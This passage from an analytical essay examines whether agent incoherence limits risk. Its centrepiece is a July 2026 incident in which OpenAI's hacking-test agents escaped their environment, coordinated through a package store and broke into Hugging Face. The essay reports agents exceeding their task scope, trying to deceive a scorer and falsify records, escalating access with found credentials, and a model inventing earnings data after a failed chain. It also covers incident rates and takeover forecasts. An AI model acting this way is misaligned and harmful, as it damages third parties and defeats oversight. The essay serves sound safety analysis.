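Longer tasks also bring more obstacles per run. If an agent has a 1% chance of starting a dangerous chain of actions in each hour, a 16-hour run has about a 15% chance of containing one. But sixteen one-hour runs would contain about as many, so the total rises only if companies give agents more work overall, as OpenAI has.

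The reply would hold if chains got longer at the same rate as tasks. This could happen, since defenders can use the same models to find and remove stray keys before another agent comes across them. But they would have to keep up with a horizon that doubles about every four months, which makes it roughly eight times longer after a year. If agents complete a certain chain 15% of the time in January, and nobody changes the system, they will complete it about half the time by the following January.

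## What tests and incidents of 2026 show

The success rates so far come from invented examples or assigned tasks, but in July 2026 agents completed a real chain of workarounds that nobody had assigned. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Several hundred of them got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a great deal of confusion and wasted work, which makes the case a good test of whether confusion prevents harm.

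### An impossible task

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions said that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. But the benchmark's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally given many agents a task with no legitimate solution.

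About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest, as far as the investigators could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

### How the attack unfolded

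Each agent was supposed to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store. Others found the request and replied, and the agents came to use the store as a message board.

| Date in July | Stage |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI starts the tests, with at least tens of thousands of agents |
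| 8 | Agents set up the main message board and soon find a way to work out the flag for any task |
| 9 | Agents gain wider access to the internet, and one begins assigning work to others |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11, morning | The same agent gets Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files |
| 11, afternoon | Another agent runs its own commands on those servers |
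| 12 | Agents reach administrator-level access, but many runs end suddenly, including those of the leading coordinators |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

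Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents faced far fewer real obstacles: they had to reach the internet, find credentials, read internal files, run their own commands and then widen their access. Anyone judging the attack's difficulty by the number of actions would have thought it practically impossible.

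### The mistake behind the attack

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags for a perfect score, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in a forbidden way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had no such check.

The agents spent the next few days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist in the form they imagined. Some tried to make impossible tasks solvable, and others tried to make their records look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find transcripts or code there showing how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. Many also hoped to find solutions, but the scorer seems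 to have been the main reason for about 60%. These figures are approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

Premise 3 is that a run that loses coherence either ends or wanders harmlessly. Here, a false belief about the scoring kept the runs going. Agents that had understood the scoring correctly would probably have cheated on the first night, stopped, and left Hugging Face alone. Hundreds of agents shared the mistake. The agent that started the board told its successor that the scorer was strict, so the error spread through the same messages as useful discoveries. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this error looks more like bias than variance, since it was much the same from run to run.

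The case also resembles the exception for reward misspecification, since the agents were trying to get a passing score by means the developers had ruled out. But a badly designed reward can't explain all of it, because the instructions stated the restriction clearly and the agents discussed it at length while looking for ways around it.

### Errors, false starts and lost runs

The agents made many other mistakes. Some set up experiments to learn what happened after an agent submitted its answer. Several triggered their own signals by accident, then apologised to the board for the false alarm. These experiments had largely stopped by the end of the first morning. A coordinating agent later revived them and had other agents recruit volunteers. The volunteers' attempts on July 10 all seem to have failed, but on July 11 one volunteer succeeded with help from several other agents and revealed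 the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Crashes badly confused the agents, whose working environments sometimes reset without warning. One agent volunteered to cause a reset deliberately and never returned. The others grew more worried over the next ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. An early theory was that memory errors caused the resets, until too many agents reported resets with no shortage of memory. Another agent saw a pattern in a handful of cases and told its colleagues to prepare for the next wave, but the wave did not come at the predicted time.

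The agents' teamwork was uneven. They developed rules for claiming ownership of shared work and for vetoing risky plans, and often followed them. But one agent announced a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another mistakenly impersonated a colleague and triggered an action nobody wanted. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. On July 13, when agents lost access to systems they had been using, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

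Wijk and colleagues also saw poor judgement in the GPT-5.6 Sol agents they used to analyse most of the transcripts. The agents missed a lot of data, invented differences between two datasets and sometimes adopted the point of view of the attackers they were reading about. The investigators considered them much less reliable than human researchers, although the same model had contributed to a successful break-in a few weeks earlier.

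The agents never reached their own goal during the period the investigators studied, but this did not protect Hugging Face. The agents found no general way to get past the scorer, and nothing at Hugging Face that solved the problem. The investigators could not tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### How the group outlasted its members

The many individual failures mattered little because no single run had to complete the whole chain. The agent that started the board asked for Hugging Face credentials on the morning of July 9, and a different agent found some about a day later. After that agent read internal files, another reproduced the method and published it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Yet another agent was the first to run its own commands on the servers.

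Agents also handed work over deliberately. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then became the coordinator and assigned work to many of the others. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the group would learn something either way. These volunteers had drifted from their assigned tasks, and their drift made the group more effective.

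When agents share their results, a success that one reaches through erratic behaviour helps them all, while a failure spoils only one run. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has five links and each agent has a one-in-200 chance of finding the way past any given link. One agent working alone would complete all five about once in 320 billion attempts. If 700 agents try and share every success, the chance that at least one gets past a given link is 97%, and the chance that the group gets past all five is about 86%. This assumes that the agents' failures are independent. Copies of one model often fail in the same ways, so the real advantage would be smaller, although the agents in July did try a wide variety of approaches.

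The attack slowed sharply at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators had identified as leading coordinators were inactive by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but think that something external ended the runs. The remaining agents achieved little, and Hugging Face shut them out the next day. These events do not look like agents losing coherence one by one.

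Much remained after the group suddenly lost so many members. On July 13, the remaining agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain that access. OpenAI had already deleted an earlier message board on July 6, but new agents built another within two days. The research model had been in training while earlier boards existed, so it may have learned there that other agents could help it.

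Ethical objections didn't stop many agents either. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. One acknowledged that it was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. The investigators' search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

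### Two months of warnings

The best defence of premise 5 was that failed chains give defenders time to react. OpenAI had many such failures. On May 8, more than two months before the break-in, an agent in training could not open the files that a spreadsheet task referred to, and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package store. By May 26 other agents had reached the internet that way, and an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it.

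On July 4 the agents used the package store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI investigated, found that someone had gained administrator control of the store, fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. It linked its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

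Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, and Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, both stress these missed chances. They are right to, although each sign was probably harder to interpret at the time than in hindsight. The earlier calculation assumed that a defender who notices a failed chain prevents the next one. Clumsy agents produce more warnings, but the warnings help only if defenders understand them. OpenAI noticed several failed chains and closed some of the gaps, but did not recognise that they were parts of the same problem.

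### A warning or an artificial case?

Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning and thinks the next one may be less visible. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she says she had expected a few agents to look for answer keys, and was surprised by the number of agents involved, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks, and their attempts to falsify records. She expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to keep an unauthorised operation running secretly inside an AI company. She believes such an operation could eventually lead to a takeover if the company kept handing over its work and safety checks to AI systems.

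OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, but its technical report supports a more cautious reading. The agents were running in a hacking test with none of the safeguards that protect the public versions, and the model that did most of the work was a research prototype trained for persistence that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe, and that the propensity for such behaviour can fall more than 100-fold in its production setting. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly careful.

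OpenAI's own account of how the trouble began weakens the cautious reading, though that reading is still a good reason not to expect the same thing from an office assistant soon. The agent that tried to get out on May 8 was filling in a spreadsheet, and the agent that left the first note for others on May 12 needed a protein database. Neither task had anything to do with hacking, but both agents had met an obstacle they could not get past legitimately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation, and such tasks are common in ordinary work.

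A 100-fold reduction would be valuable, but if the starting rate were one run in a hundred, a million runs would still produce a hundred cases. The reduction also depends on OpenAI leaving the safeguards on. The company had deliberately removed them in the setting where the incident happened, and it will presumably have reasons to do so again.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different parts of the argument about incoherence. The cautious one is mostly about how often agents start a dangerous chain of actions, while Cotra's is more about how far they can get once they have started. The July attack is hard to dismiss as evidence on the second question, but her forecast of a takeover requires several further steps that the incident does not test. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents aimed to hide from people rather than from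 automatic checks.

### The chains that went nowhere

Incident reports are seriously biased evidence about premise 4. If an agent hits an obstacle, gets confused and gives up, nobody writes a report. The successful chains become public, and a reader who sees only those will conclude that agents nearly always succeed.

The July investigation has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main message board. At least tens of thousands of agents started, but only about 1,200 reached the board, a few percent at most. Some of the rest may have solved their task properly, while others may have stalled, looped or run out of budget, as premise 4 predicts. The transcripts show in detail how the group survived its members' failures, but contain almost nothing about how often incoherence stopped an agent before it met the group.

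Companies have begun to disclose less successful attempts too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a model that searched for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts to get information it needed. When this chain of actions failed, the model gave the user made-up earnings data. OpenAI now lets any employee report a suspected incident and aims to publish the simple ones within six business days. This should bring more failures to light, but it won't show how often they happen.

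Calculating a rate requires counting the runs in which nothing happened, which the UK AI Security Institute has done twice. In one set of tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate in those conditions could reasonably be between about 4% and 15%. An unsanctioned action may be only the first step in a chain, so this result is better evidence of how often agents start such chains than of how often they complete them.

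For the second result, the institute ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the agent carried out a complete attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

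A third count comes from Anthropic's review of its own hacking tests, described earlier, which found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, all of which depended on a configuration error. The company disclosed on July 30 that the break-ins affected three real organisations. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one it had not released.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share of runs |
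|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unsanctioned actions | 8.2% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unrequested simulated attack, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unrequested simulated attack, GPT-6 Astra before release | 29.2% |
| Anthropic | Unauthorised access to a real organisation | 0.004% |

The highest of these rates is about 7,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in opportunity, since an agent in a simulation can always reach a target if the designers put one there. None of the figures gives the rate for an agent doing a company's accounts. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is more informative because both faced the same test. The newer model completed the attack four to five times as often.

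This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target in its test. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of the institute's runs, so it must have started one in at least that many. OpenAI may have tested a later version, or the institute's simulation may have presented a kind of opportunity that Astra's training did not cover. If the second explanation is right, the restraint OpenAI measured is real but limited to situations that its training covered. Until someone runs both tests on the same version, the institute's result is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's finding alone.

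### The premises after these cases

The July attack weakens premise 3 more than the other premises. The agents were wrong about the scorer, about what they could learn from Hugging Face and about why their environments kept resetting, but they continued anyway. Some errors ended individual runs, but the central error prolonged the attack, and other agents could continue the work of those that failed.

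The evidence also counts against premise 5. Credentials discovered by one agent became useful to hundreds of agents, so the number of runs that make a breakthrough is a poor measure of the danger when runs can communicate. OpenAI's slow reaction is weaker evidence, because a company can learn to respond faster, and OpenAI has since announced stricter monitoring. The difference between Sol and Astra counts against premise 6, though it is one comparison in one simulation, on a pre-release model.

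In these cases, premise 1 still holds in its basic form, since the agents had to get past several obstacles in order and some of their other projects failed at the last one. But premise 1 was about the length of a chain, and no single agent has to stay coherent for the whole length if a group divides the chain into pieces short enough for each member.

The tests and incidents of 2026 provide little evidence for or against premise 2. Many agents ran for several days and produced transcripts of millions of tokens, which shows that long runs can stay productive. But nobody has compared the early hours of these runs with the later ones, so the agents may well have become less coherent over time without this showing in the results.

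Premise 4 holds best for agents working alone. At most a few percent of the agents launched in July reached the message board, and only a handful made the discoveries that the rest relied on. Anthropic's count also supports the premise, but the institute's 29.2% is far too high to call rare. Few runs reach a dangerous action when the opportunity is rare or the agent has to find every step itself. Both conditions depend more on how people set up the system than on how soon the agent becomes incoherent.
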